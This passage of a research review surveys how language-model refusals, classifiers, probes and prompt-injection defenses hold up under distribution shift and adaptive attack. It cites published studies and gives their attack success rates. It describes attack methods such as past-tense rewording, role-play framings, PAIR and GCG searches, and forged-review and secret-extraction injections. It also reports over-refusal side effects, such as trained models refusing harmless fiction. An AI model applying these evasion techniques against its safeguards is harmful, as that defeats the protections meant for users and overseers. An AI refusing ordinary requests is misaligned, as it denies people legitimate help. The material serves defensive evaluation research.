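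The disguised test prompts were new to the model, but the same process had generated the training prompts, so the 2.5% is mainly evidence that the model could handle prompts like those it was trained on. The 16.0% on human-written jailbreaks is a better estimate of how it would handle unfamiliar kinds of prompts. All the test prompts were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for ones that would defeat the trained models. The experiment therefore shows that robustness can carry over from one distribution of requests to another, but it doesn't measure adversarial robustness.

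### Filling a single gap

The past-tense experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion concerns a much narrower gap in training. Rewording each request in the past tense up to 20 times raised attack success on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, but a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests. The change of wording therefore accounts for 56 points of the rise, and retrying for the other 31.

Another tested model, R2D2, had been adversarially trained against GCG, an attack that uses the target's gradients to search for a string of text. Rewording requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate against R2D2 from 23% to 98%, the highest rate among the eight models in the main comparison. R2D2 was already the weakest on direct requests, so its adversarial training may not have caused this vulnerability, but the training clearly didn't protect it from a change of tense.

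Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to close the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests and paired each version with a refusal. They trained the model on these pairs mixed with ordinary conversations in several proportions, then tested the resulting models on 50 other harmful requests, again with 20 attempts each.

| Refusals as a share of the added training data | Attack success with past-tense requests | Harmless borderline requests refused |
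|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to close the gap, though the models that resisted the attack almost completely also refused many more harmless requests. The attacker could retry, but only with the type of rewording that training had covered. Kindermans and Staats got a similar result with pictures of curves, where attackers found few errors in regions that training had covered thoroughly. This experiment gives no reason to expect protection against other rewordings. For example, a developer would have to separately test future-tense versions, which had succeeded on 25% of requests to the original GPT-3.5 Turbo.

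### Refusals that appear on some attempts

A model might fail on an unfamiliar prompt because it can't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm only some of the time. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 5,000 harmful requests paired with direct refusals and 30,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They then tested the models on familiar kinds of harmful request and on four kinds they had left out of training.

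The table gives attack success rates for the smaller model. "One answer" means the model always chose the most likely next word. For "safest of 64", Wang and colleagues drew 64 random answers to each prompt and counted an attack as successful only if all 64 were harmful. The last column is for a different training method, described below.

| Test prompts | Refusal training, one answer | Refusal training, safest of 64 | Safety reasoning, one answer |
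|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Cipher-based prompts | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

Refusal training worked well on familiar requests and poorly on all four new kinds. More data of the same sort didn't reliably help. Compared with a version trained on only 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless requests, the model in the table failed less often on familiar requests (3.5% instead of 7.5%) and past-tense ones (50% instead of 66%). But it failed more often on handwritten jailbreaks (45.5% instead of 31.5%) and persuasion (92% instead of 84%). Harmful requests made up a smaller share of the larger dataset, which may explain some of these increases.

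The results for the safest of 64 answers are much better, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it consistently. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time, without recognizing any harm, would still have a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 attempts. Repeating the test with harmless prompts would show how much the occasional refusals depend on the prompt being harmful. On about a third of the persuasion prompts, however, all 64 answers were harmful, so the model can rarely have refused those prompts at all.

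The same inconsistency also helps an attacker. Let *q* be the probability that a random answer to a particular prompt is harmful. If the answers are independent, all *N* of them are harmful with probability *q*ᴺ, which is the failure rate when only the safest answer counts. With *q* = 0.9 and 64 answers, that rate is about 0.1%, although an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding on the first attempt. Even with *q* = 0.02, an attacker with 64 attempts has a 73% chance of success under the repeated-attempt formula. Unless *q* is exactly 0 or 1, drawing more answers lowers the failure rate when only the safest answer counts and raises the attacker's chance of success.

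A developer could use the inconsistency by generating many answers and showing the user only the safest, but that would require a reliable judge and a lot of extra computation. Otherwise, the developer has to make the model refuse more consistently.

### Reasoning before answering

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues trained the model to reason about a request before answering it. They gave GPT-4o harmful requests with written guidelines for working in steps, reflecting on its progress, scoring the safety of its reasoning, and basing its final answer on that score. They kept the outputs that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. Then they removed the guidelines from the prompts and trained the Llama models on the remaining prompts and outputs, so that the models would reason this way without instructions.

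For the smaller model, the average attack success rate across the four unfamiliar kinds of prompt was 61% with refusal training and 16% with safety reasoning. For the larger model, it was 69% and 15%. The training data contained no prompts of these kinds, so this was a gain in robustness to new distributions. Wang and colleagues also tested the models' coding, mathematics and use of software tools, but those tests give little evidence about over-refusal.

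The gains were smaller against PAIR, an adaptive attack in which one model uses the target's answers to revise its prompts. PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 68% for the smaller model and from 94% to 58% for the larger. Safety reasoning thus removed about three-quarters of the failures on the four new kinds of prompt but only about a third of those under adaptive search, assuming PAIR started afresh against each target, as it normally does.

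Wang and colleagues found that most successful PAIR attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios. When they placed a guideline about roles before each prompt, PAIR's success rate against the reasoning-trained models dropped to 14% for the smaller model and 4% for the larger. With the same guideline, PAIR still succeeded 96% and 84% of the time against the refusal-trained models, so the reasoning training had made the models better at using new instructions. However, the guideline was a response to attacks the researchers had already seen. An attacker who began searching with the guideline in place might find attacks that don't use invented roles.

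In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed deliberative alignment, which also trains models to reason about safety before they answer. OpenAI had trained its early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview to reason about its usage policies, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense attacks still had success rates of 84% and 78% with 20 attempts per request. A stricter judge put both at 50%. The models' reasoning summaries included statements that a request might be harmful, but the models often answered anyway because the question was about the past. Their answers tended to be less specific than those of models without such reasoning, so the attacks were less useful than the success rates suggest.

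### Making harmful answers less likely

Refusal training and safety reasoning change how a model responds to a request, but the model can still produce the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. Unlearning is meant to make the harmful answer itself improbable. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested several unlearning methods on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models on 100 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and on 1,000 harmless conversations. The training data contained no attack prompts.

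One of the methods, Safe Unlearning, minimizes a loss with three terms:

$$L=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+R^{\beta})\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid x')\big],\qquad R=\frac{p(h\mid x)}{p_0(h\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is a harmful question, *h* its harmful answer and *s* the refusal. The model in training gives an answer with probability *p*, and the original model gives it with probability *p*₀, so the ratio *R* starts at 1. The first term shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely than under the original model. The second term rewards refusing, and the third rewards helpful answers *y* to harmless prompts *x′*. The constants α, β and γ control the balance.

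Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful questions that were not in the training set. They asked the questions plainly, with ten fixed jailbreaks, and with three adaptive attacks that use the target's gradients, probabilities or answers. These are the attack success rates for Mistral:

| Training | Plain questions | Fixed jailbreaks | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 67% | 74% | 87% | 94% | 73% |
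| Refusal training | 34% | 27% | 84% | 77% | 65% |
| Safe Unlearning | 1% | 2% | 5% | 4% | 26% |

The row for refusal training is nearly a direct test of whether the two kinds of robustness are coupled. Refusal training improved shift robustness a great deal, halving failures on new plain questions and reducing failures on fixed jailbreaks by 63%. It hardly changed adversarial robustness, reducing attack success under the three searches by only 3% to 18%. The contrast was weaker on Llama, where refusal training reduced failures by 32% on plain questions, 20% on fixed jailbreaks, and 7% to 14% under search.

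Safe Unlearning improved both kinds of robustness, even though it used the same 100 harmful questions and no attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to similarities among harmful answers. A jailbreak can make a request look very different to the model, but the harmful answer remains similar, and even answers to unrelated harmful questions share phrases and steps. Making 100 harmful answers less likely can therefore make many others less likely too, whatever prompt the attacker uses.

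Their perplexity measurements support this explanation. Perplexity is lower the more probability a model assigns to a text. For harmful answers to the new questions, Mistral's perplexity was 1.84 without safety training and 1.96 after refusal training, but about 760,000 after Safe Unlearning. Refusal training had left the harmful answers almost as likely as before, so an attacker needed only to stop the model from refusing.

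A comparison between two versions of another method shows how much a plain test can miss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and one of its settings controls how far it separates their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tried two values of this setting on Llama:

| DPO setting | Plain new questions | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests refused |
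|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small separation | 0% | 34% | 48% | 8.8% |
| Large separation | 0% | 2% | 14% | 35.6% |

Both versions had perfect scores on new plain questions, but GCG succeeded 17 times as often against one as against the other. The more resistant version also refused four times as many harmless requests, so part of its advantage may come from refusing more in general. Safe Unlearning also increased over-refusal on Llama, from 4.0% to 29.6%. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because Circuit Breaker, which acts on the model's internal activations, kept over-refusal to 5.2% while none of the three searches succeeded on more than 7% of the new questions.

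Unlearning was less effective when a harmful answer could take many forms. The PAIR attacks that succeeded often involved open-ended requests, such as persuasive articles denying historical facts, which share few specific steps with other harmful answers. Unlearning was also less effective against subtle bias and requests whose harm depends on context or policy. All three searches were general-purpose attacks, and an attack designed against unlearning might succeed more often.

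### Training against attacks and changing the attack

Adversarial training instead improves resistance to attacks found by search. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied how well that resistance carries over to other attacks. Most of their experiments used language models converted into classifiers, for example to detect spam, because a classifier's errors are easier to identify than harmful answers. The largest model had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

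Each round of training ran an attack against the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The later tests also used new searches, which optimized the attack text separately for each input against the trained model.

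Training models of all sizes against GCG protected them from a stronger version of GCG and from BEAST, a different and weaker attack. Training against a weak attack helped less. When Howe and colleagues trained models on random strings and then attacked them with GCG, GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

A model's resistance to an optimized attack can depend on where the attack text appears, not only on how hard the attacker searches. During training, GCG had always placed its text at the end of the input. When Howe and colleagues moved it slightly earlier, large models kept most of their resistance but small ones lost much of theirs. When they moved it to the beginning, no model of any size resisted reliably, though they ran this test only once per model because it took a lot of compute.

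These experiments don't show whether adversarial training helps with new kinds of ordinary data. Accuracy on messages without attacks usually stayed the same or improved, but those messages came from the same source as the training data. Testing shift robustness would have required something like a new type of spam.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial training of refusals would give broader protection if it used a wider variety of attacks. They used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests. They showed the attacker no known jailbreaks. They rewarded it by multiplying a score for getting a detailed answer by a score for keeping the original intent, so turning a harmful request into a harmless one earned no reward. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the successful rewrites.

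They measured harm with a score that depends on whether the model refused (*r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise) and on how convincing (*c*) and specific (*s*) the answer was, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

$$\text{harm score}=(1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

Training on the attacker's rewrites reduced the average harm score by 43.2% across five families of attack that were not used in training. Training on prompts from the PAIR family instead reduced it by only 28.6%. The PAIR-trained version improved sharply against PAIR itself but much less against most other attacks. Because only the training attacks differed, this is good evidence that the choice of attacks affects how far the protection extends. However, the harm score can fall without any change in how often the model refuses.

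In one test against PAIR, using requests from the JailbreakBench collection, the model refused 11% of the time both before and after training. Its harm score fell by 20% only because its answers became less convincing or specific. On the other collection of requests, the score fell by 28%. Markasserithodi and colleagues single out PAIR as the attack that rewrites its prompts in response to the trained model's refusals. Against three other families, which they treat as single-turn attacks, the score fell by 46% to 75%.

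The gap between prewritten and live attacks was larger still. PAIR prompts written in advance against other models had a 0% success rate against the trained model, while a live PAIR attack on the same set of requests got past its refusals 89% of the time. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different judges and the prewritten prompts might also have failed against the original model. But a developer who used only the prewritten prompts would have concluded that the model was immune to PAIR.

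Adversarial training had mixed results against translation into less widely used languages, such as Zulu and Guarani, which was the attack most like an ordinary distribution shift. The harm score fell slightly on one collection of requests, from 0.091 to 0.079. On JailbreakBench it rose from 0.040 to 0.115, and the refusal rate dropped from 92% to 77%. The harm scores are all low, but the JailbreakBench results suggest that adversarial training in one language can weaken refusals in another.

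Some of the protection also came from refusing fiction. In one test, the trained model answered all 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it refused 56% of 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, including 92% of those about safe contexts such as games and stories. The attacker had often used fictional framings, so the model had learned to treat fiction as a sign of harm. These refusals would affect novelists more than attackers, who could switch to a non-fictional framing.

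### Teaching a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training teaches a model that already refuses a plain request to respond the same way when a jailbreak surrounds the request. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. For each model, they collected roughly 800 to 1,300 examples in which it refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version, then trained it to respond to the jailbreak version with its own earlier refusal.

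On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9% after training. Over-refusal increased considerably, and the trained model answered only about 75% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Irpan and colleagues hadn't included harmless examples in the training data to prevent this, and they expect that adding them would help. The test mixed jailbreaks seen in training with unfamiliar ones, all prepared in advance, so it measures generalization to a partly new set of prompts, not resistance to attacks optimized against the trained model.

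Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) added such a search in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. They compared the method used by Irpan and colleagues, which trains on refusals written in advance, with a version that trains on whatever the model currently writes. In the new version, the model answers a disguised request *x̃*, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request *x*, evaluates each word or word fragment *y_t* of the answer:

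$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here π_θ is the probability under the model in training, π_T is the probability under the frozen copy, and *y*_{<*t*} is the answer up to that point. If the model starts to comply, δ_t is large, because the frozen copy would have been refusing and assigns those words a very low probability. Training reduces this difference, which corrects the mistakes the model is making at that stage, whereas training on prepared refusals only gives it text to imitate.

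Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests with disguised versions and tested them on 100 others. They used fixed jailbreaks first. For the adaptive test, they trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, rewarding it when the target gave a harmful answer. These are the attack success rates for the two Qwen3 models:

| Model and training | Fixed jailbreaks | Attacker trained against the model |
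|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prepared refusals | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, model's own answers | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, prepared refusals | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, model's own answers | 0% | 1% |

The two versions of Qwen3-4B scored the same on fixed jailbreaks and differed only against the adaptive attacker. On the third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, both methods made the model about equally resistant to the attacker. But the version trained on prepared refusals also refused many more harmless requests, and its accuracy fell below 10% on three tests of general ability, so its resistance had little practical value.

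Among these experiments, this is the strongest evidence that training on a fixed set of examples can produce resistance to a new search. The trained attacker was not used in training the models, yet it almost always failed against those trained on their own answers. The attacker was capable, succeeding 97% of the time on average against the original models, compared with 32% to 38% for the fixed jailbreaks. But even 0 successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 3%. The attacker was also a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed amount of training, so a larger one, or one trained for longer, might still find prompts that work.

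## Tests of the same defense with fixed prompts and with adaptive attackers

Live attacks were far more successful than prewritten ones in Franco's comparison of three Claude models, and again in CHASE. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how widespread this gap is by attacking twelve published defenses with methods tuned to each. For most of the defenses, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

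Only two of the twelve defenses were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its own user. A model resists an injection by ignoring an instruction rather than refusing a request, so those ten results are only indirect evidence about refusals, but they are still useful for comparing fixed and adaptive tests of the same system.

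Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, attacker models trained with reinforcement learning, an automated search that revises earlier attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defense they chose the methods they expected to work best. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks. Where a defense works with several models, the figure is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

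| Type of defense | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Extra standing instructions | RPO 98% | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers 100% | StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate filter | none tested | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | none tested | MELON 89%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

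(The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's.)

PIGuard was the most robust defense, but it reduced the share of normal tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

For refusals, the result on Circuit Breakers matters most. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had found that none of three general-purpose searches succeeded against a model trained with Circuit Breakers on more than 7% of new harmful questions. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker model the original paper's description of the method, trained it against the defended model, and succeeded on every request. The two teams used different requests and may have used different versions of the defense, so the difference between 7% and 100% only roughly measures what the stronger attack added. Still, the result is a good reason for caution about other defenses tested only against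 general-purpose attacks.

### Fixed and adaptive scores for the same systems

A published success rate and a later attack often differ in requests, judges and models as well as in the attacker's skill. Nasr and colleagues removed most of these differences in their prompt-injection tests. They combined four models with seven defenses, or with none, and attacked all 32 combinations on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents (models that use tools such as email and calendars). One test used a single attack template that comes with the benchmark. The other was the automated search, with up to 800 queries per task. These are some of the results:

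| System | Fixed template | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B with defensive training) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defense | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defense | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

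The fixed template never succeeded against 12 of the 32 combinations, but the search succeeded against those 12 on 47% to 89% of tasks. A perfect score on the fixed test therefore did not establish adversarial robustness, and it gave little indication of how often the search would succeed.

The fixed scores partly tracked the adaptive ones, however, with a correlation of about 0.62 between the two success rates across all 32 combinations. The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, which was also the hardest of the four models for the search to beat under every defense. The combinations reuse the same few models and tasks, so 0.62 is not a reliable estimate for systems in general, but it counts against any claim that the two kinds of test are unrelated.

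MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and treats any tool action that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed template got past it 23% of the time. A search that used no information about the defense reached 76%, and one that used information about how MELON works reached 95%. Most of the increase came from searching, and a smaller part from using information about the defense.

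Even the search succeeded on only 69% of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that human participants also attempted. At least one participant succeeded on every combination. The comparison favors the humans, because many people tried each combination and the search had a single run. Still, a developer can't treat failure by one automated attacker as proof of safety.

### If every defense eventually breaks

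A skeptic could argue that a determined attacker beats every defense, so the gap between the two scores reflects the attacker's budget and is weak evidence about shift robustness. Nasr and colleagues' study doesn't rule this out, because it tested whether an attacker with ample computing power could break each defense, not how hard that would be. If attacks succeed close to 100% of the time on every system, there is almost no difference between systems for another measurement to predict.

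The effort needed to break a system does vary, though, and the fixed test predicted that effort better than it predicted final success. Over the 32 combinations, the correlation between the fixed template's success rate and the median number of queries is about −0.75, so systems that did well on the fixed test usually took more queries to break. MetaSecAlign's defensive training reduced the template's success rate from 35% to 5%. It reduced the search's success rate only from 100% to 96%, but raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37. The medians leave out tasks on which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort for the most resistant systems.

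A system's score on fixed prompts only loosely predicts how many queries an adaptive attacker will need to break it. Among the 12 combinations with a perfect score on fixed prompts, the median number of queries needed ranged from 20 to 110, and 20 is hardly more than undefended Gemini required.

The share of submissions that worked in the human competition also indicates how much effort an attack took. On one task, MELON cut this share from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, but the share went from 1.9% to 2.4% for GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. MELON seems to have greatly increased the effort needed to attack Gemini but not GPT-5, although a single task is weak evidence and participants varied widely in skill.

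### Separating feedback from repetition

An adaptive attacker makes many attempts and also learns from the replies. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated these two advantages. Each of its 21 scenarios gives a defending model a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and lets an attacking model control part of the input. A program checks the output for a forbidden result, such as a leaked password. Most scenarios involve injection or disclosure of private data, so the results are also indirect evidence about refusals.

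Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 battles. Every battle lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered all the earlier rounds, and the defender started afresh each time. These are the shares of battles that the attacker had won by a given round:

| Round | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
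| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost no successful attacks, and attack success was still rising when the battles ended. The first round resembles one-shot persuasion and is not a test with fixed prompts, because the attacker writes a new prompt for each battle.

Repetition alone might explain the increase. Attackers won 0.3% of all battles in the first round. By the repeated-attempt formula, 15 independent attempts at that rate would win at most 4.7%, less than the actual total of 11.4%. But there were only three first-round wins, so the true rate might be as high as 0.9%, enough to account for the total.

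In a separate, more decisive experiment, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts each on three of the scenarios, either with or without access to their earlier attempts and the replies. Those with access won 13 of 36 battles, and those without won none. Eleven of the 13 wins came from Opus as the attacker and two from GPT-5.4, so feedback helps some attackers more than others. The theory of independent attempts leaves out the advantage of learning from earlier attempts.

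The defender can also benefit from memory. The attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defending model could see the previous rounds, and to 14.8% when the researchers also told the attacker that it was in a continuing conversation. An attacker can avoid this disadvantage by opening a new session for every attempt, so a developer could make attacks harder by tracking attempts across sessions.

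Jain and colleagues then saved the inputs from 62 successful live battles and replayed them as fixed prompts against all three defenders. The inputs worked in 67% of trials against the original target and 12% of trials against the other two models. A developer who tested a model only with attacks found on other models would therefore have missed most of what a live attacker could find.

Attacks borrowed from other models still ranked the three defenders in the same order as live attacks did. They succeeded in 2.7% of trials against Opus, 7.3% against GPT-5.4 and 40.3% against Gemini. Gemini's last place is secure, but the order of the other two depends on the scoring rule. Under a broader rule that counts protected text anywhere in the output, live attacks succeeded in 15.2% of trials against Opus and 10.8% against GPT-5.4.

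A model's resistance also varies widely between scenarios, which overall rankings don't show. In a larger follow-up, attackers extracted a previous user's secret from Opus in 30 of 60 battles and from Gemini in 3 of 60. When they tried to get a weak paper accepted with forged reviews, they never succeeded against Opus but succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 battles. Adding a paragraph that told the models to distrust later contradictory text cut successful forged-review attacks from 13 in 45 battles to none, but successful secret extractions stayed at 18 in 45.

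### An attacker who can only choose among prepared prompts

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studies safety routing, in which a system sends each request to whichever of several models it expects to handle it most safely. The paper covers distribution shift as well as a case between fixed prompts and adaptive attackers, in which attackers know which model they face but can't write new attacks.

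The routing results concern a shift to new categories of harm. When test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, a predictor that read the requests had an 86% chance of ranking one that a model would answer harmfully above one it would not. When whole categories were new, the chance fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. It also became harder to predict which model would be safest. Choosing a model from past data rather than with hindsight raised the rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points on familiar categories and by 4.5 to 11.3 points on new ones. The size of this effect depended heavily on the judge and the benchmark.

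For the attacks, Bhatti and Vaddina reanalyzed recorded runs in which agents had loaded add-on instructions containing an injection. They compared three attackers, all limited to a handful of published templates:

- A static attacker always used the most common template and succeeded in 70.3% of runs.
- A generic attacker chose the template that had worked best across all the models in earlier runs and succeeded in 70.2%.
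- A targeted attacker chose the best template for each model and succeeded in 80.6%.

The experiment doesn't show clearly how much the attacker gained from knowing the target. The gain appears to be about ten points, but the recorded runs covered the models' settings unevenly. When the researchers matched the settings, the gain was 15.0 points if each group of matched runs counted equally and 2.0 points if each run did. The 2.0-point gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

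One effect remained after the matching. With the targeted attacker's templates, GPT-5.4 pointed out the injection in 3.0% of runs, down from 22.6%, and a simple word-list check that didn't depend on the judge showed the same drop. The attack succeeded in 0.4% of runs with a warning and 63% of those without one, though the same judge labeled both the warnings and the successes, which may exaggerate the contrast. No other model's warnings became rarer, so this is evidence about one model. It suggests that even an attacker restricted to old prompts can find ones that a particular model fails to flag, which an average over all prompts would hide.

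### Google's probes on changed traffic and new disguises

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests detectors that flag requests for help with cyberattacks and work alongside a model's refusals. It compares ordinary shifts with attacks more directly than any of the studies above. A probe is a small classifier that takes the protected model's internal activations as input, so running it takes almost no extra compute. Google DeepMind trained its probes mostly on short prompts and then tested them on other kinds of prompts. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each detector missed and, in the last column, the share of harmless security questions that it flagged.

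| Detector | Short plain requests | Very long prompts | Conversations | Published jailbreaks | New disguises | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 10.1% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Redesigned probe, different scoring rule | 8.1% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
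| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

The standard probe missed most attacks in very long prompts because it averaged over the whole text, of which the harmful part was a tiny fraction. The redesigned probe uses the most suspicious short stretch instead. This nearly eliminated the misses on long prompts, without any training on them, but hardly changed the misses on attacks that disguised requests in new ways. The redesign solved a technical problem specific to long prompts, so a large gain in robustness to that realistic shift brought almost no gain against disguised requests.

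The redesigned probe caught published jailbreaks more often than plain requests, perhaps because the jailbreaks' odd wording is easy to detect. It missed only 2.4% of the published jailbreaks but 42.5% of newly written disguised requests, so a developer who tested it only on published jailbreaks would have badly underestimated how often new ones get through.

Google DeepMind calls the new disguises "adaptive red teaming", but the term is too strong, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single attempt without seeing how the probe reacted. The researchers had also tried a version with feedback, but it was not significantly better, so they kept the simpler one. An attacker working directly against the probe might succeed more often, and Google DeepMind concludes in the paper that its methods do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

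Other comparisons in the same data make the two kinds of robustness look more closely related. Across all 16 detectors, the miss rates for conversations and for new disguises have a correlation of about 0.76. Part of this comes from two detectors that flag nearly everything. They had the fewest misses on both tests, but they also flagged more than 70% of harmless conversations about security. Without them, the correlation is about 0.60. Similarly, the scoring rule in the third row of the table nearly halved the misses on new disguises but nearly doubled the false alarms on harmless questions.

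### Anthropic's classifiers on live traffic and under paid attack

Anthropic's classifiers guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, in which one classifier screens the user's prompt and another screens the model's answer as it is generated. Both were trained on synthetic examples that follow written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this system with three successors. The first evaluates the prompt and answer together, the second adds a first-stage classifier that uses less compute and decides what needs closer inspection, and the third uses a probe for that first stage.

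Human testers tried to find a single strategy that would get the model to answer eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Live traffic refused | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
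| Prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Nearly all live traffic is harmless, so the refusal rate in this table mainly measures over-refusal and doesn't measure how many unfamiliar harmful requests got through. The original system refused the most live traffic and also had the most vulnerabilities, so the later systems did not become more robust just by refusing more.

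The differences between the later systems are uncertain. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 28 per million, a range that includes the rates of all the others. Ranking the systems by how long testers took to find attacks gives a different order. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four attacks that unlocked all eight questions on the original system, and 100 hours to find the only such attack on its first successor. The one serious vulnerability in the newest system took 30 hours to find, although it did not unlock every question.

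The effort needed to break a defense also depends on who is attacking. Testers in Anthropic's program made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding an attack that unlocked all eight questions, but experts outside the program found some with a lot of work and automated tools.

An attack that gets past the classifiers may leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 could reason under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the original system. Its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A success rate that only counts harmful answers doesn't measure this loss.

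## What happens inside the model when it refuses or fails to

A model may give a harmful answer because it failed to detect the harm in the request, or because it detected the harm and answered anyway. These failures need different fixes, so it matters whether unfamiliar requests and attacks tend to cause the same one. The answer alone doesn't show which failure occurred, but researchers who have the model's weights can look for the cause in its internal calculations.

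### Finding a refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the difference between two points gives a direction.

To find a refusal direction, researchers run the model on a set *H* of harmful prompts and a set *B* of harmless ones. They record the activations *h*(*x*) at one layer and one token position near the end of each prompt, then subtract one average from the other:

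$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

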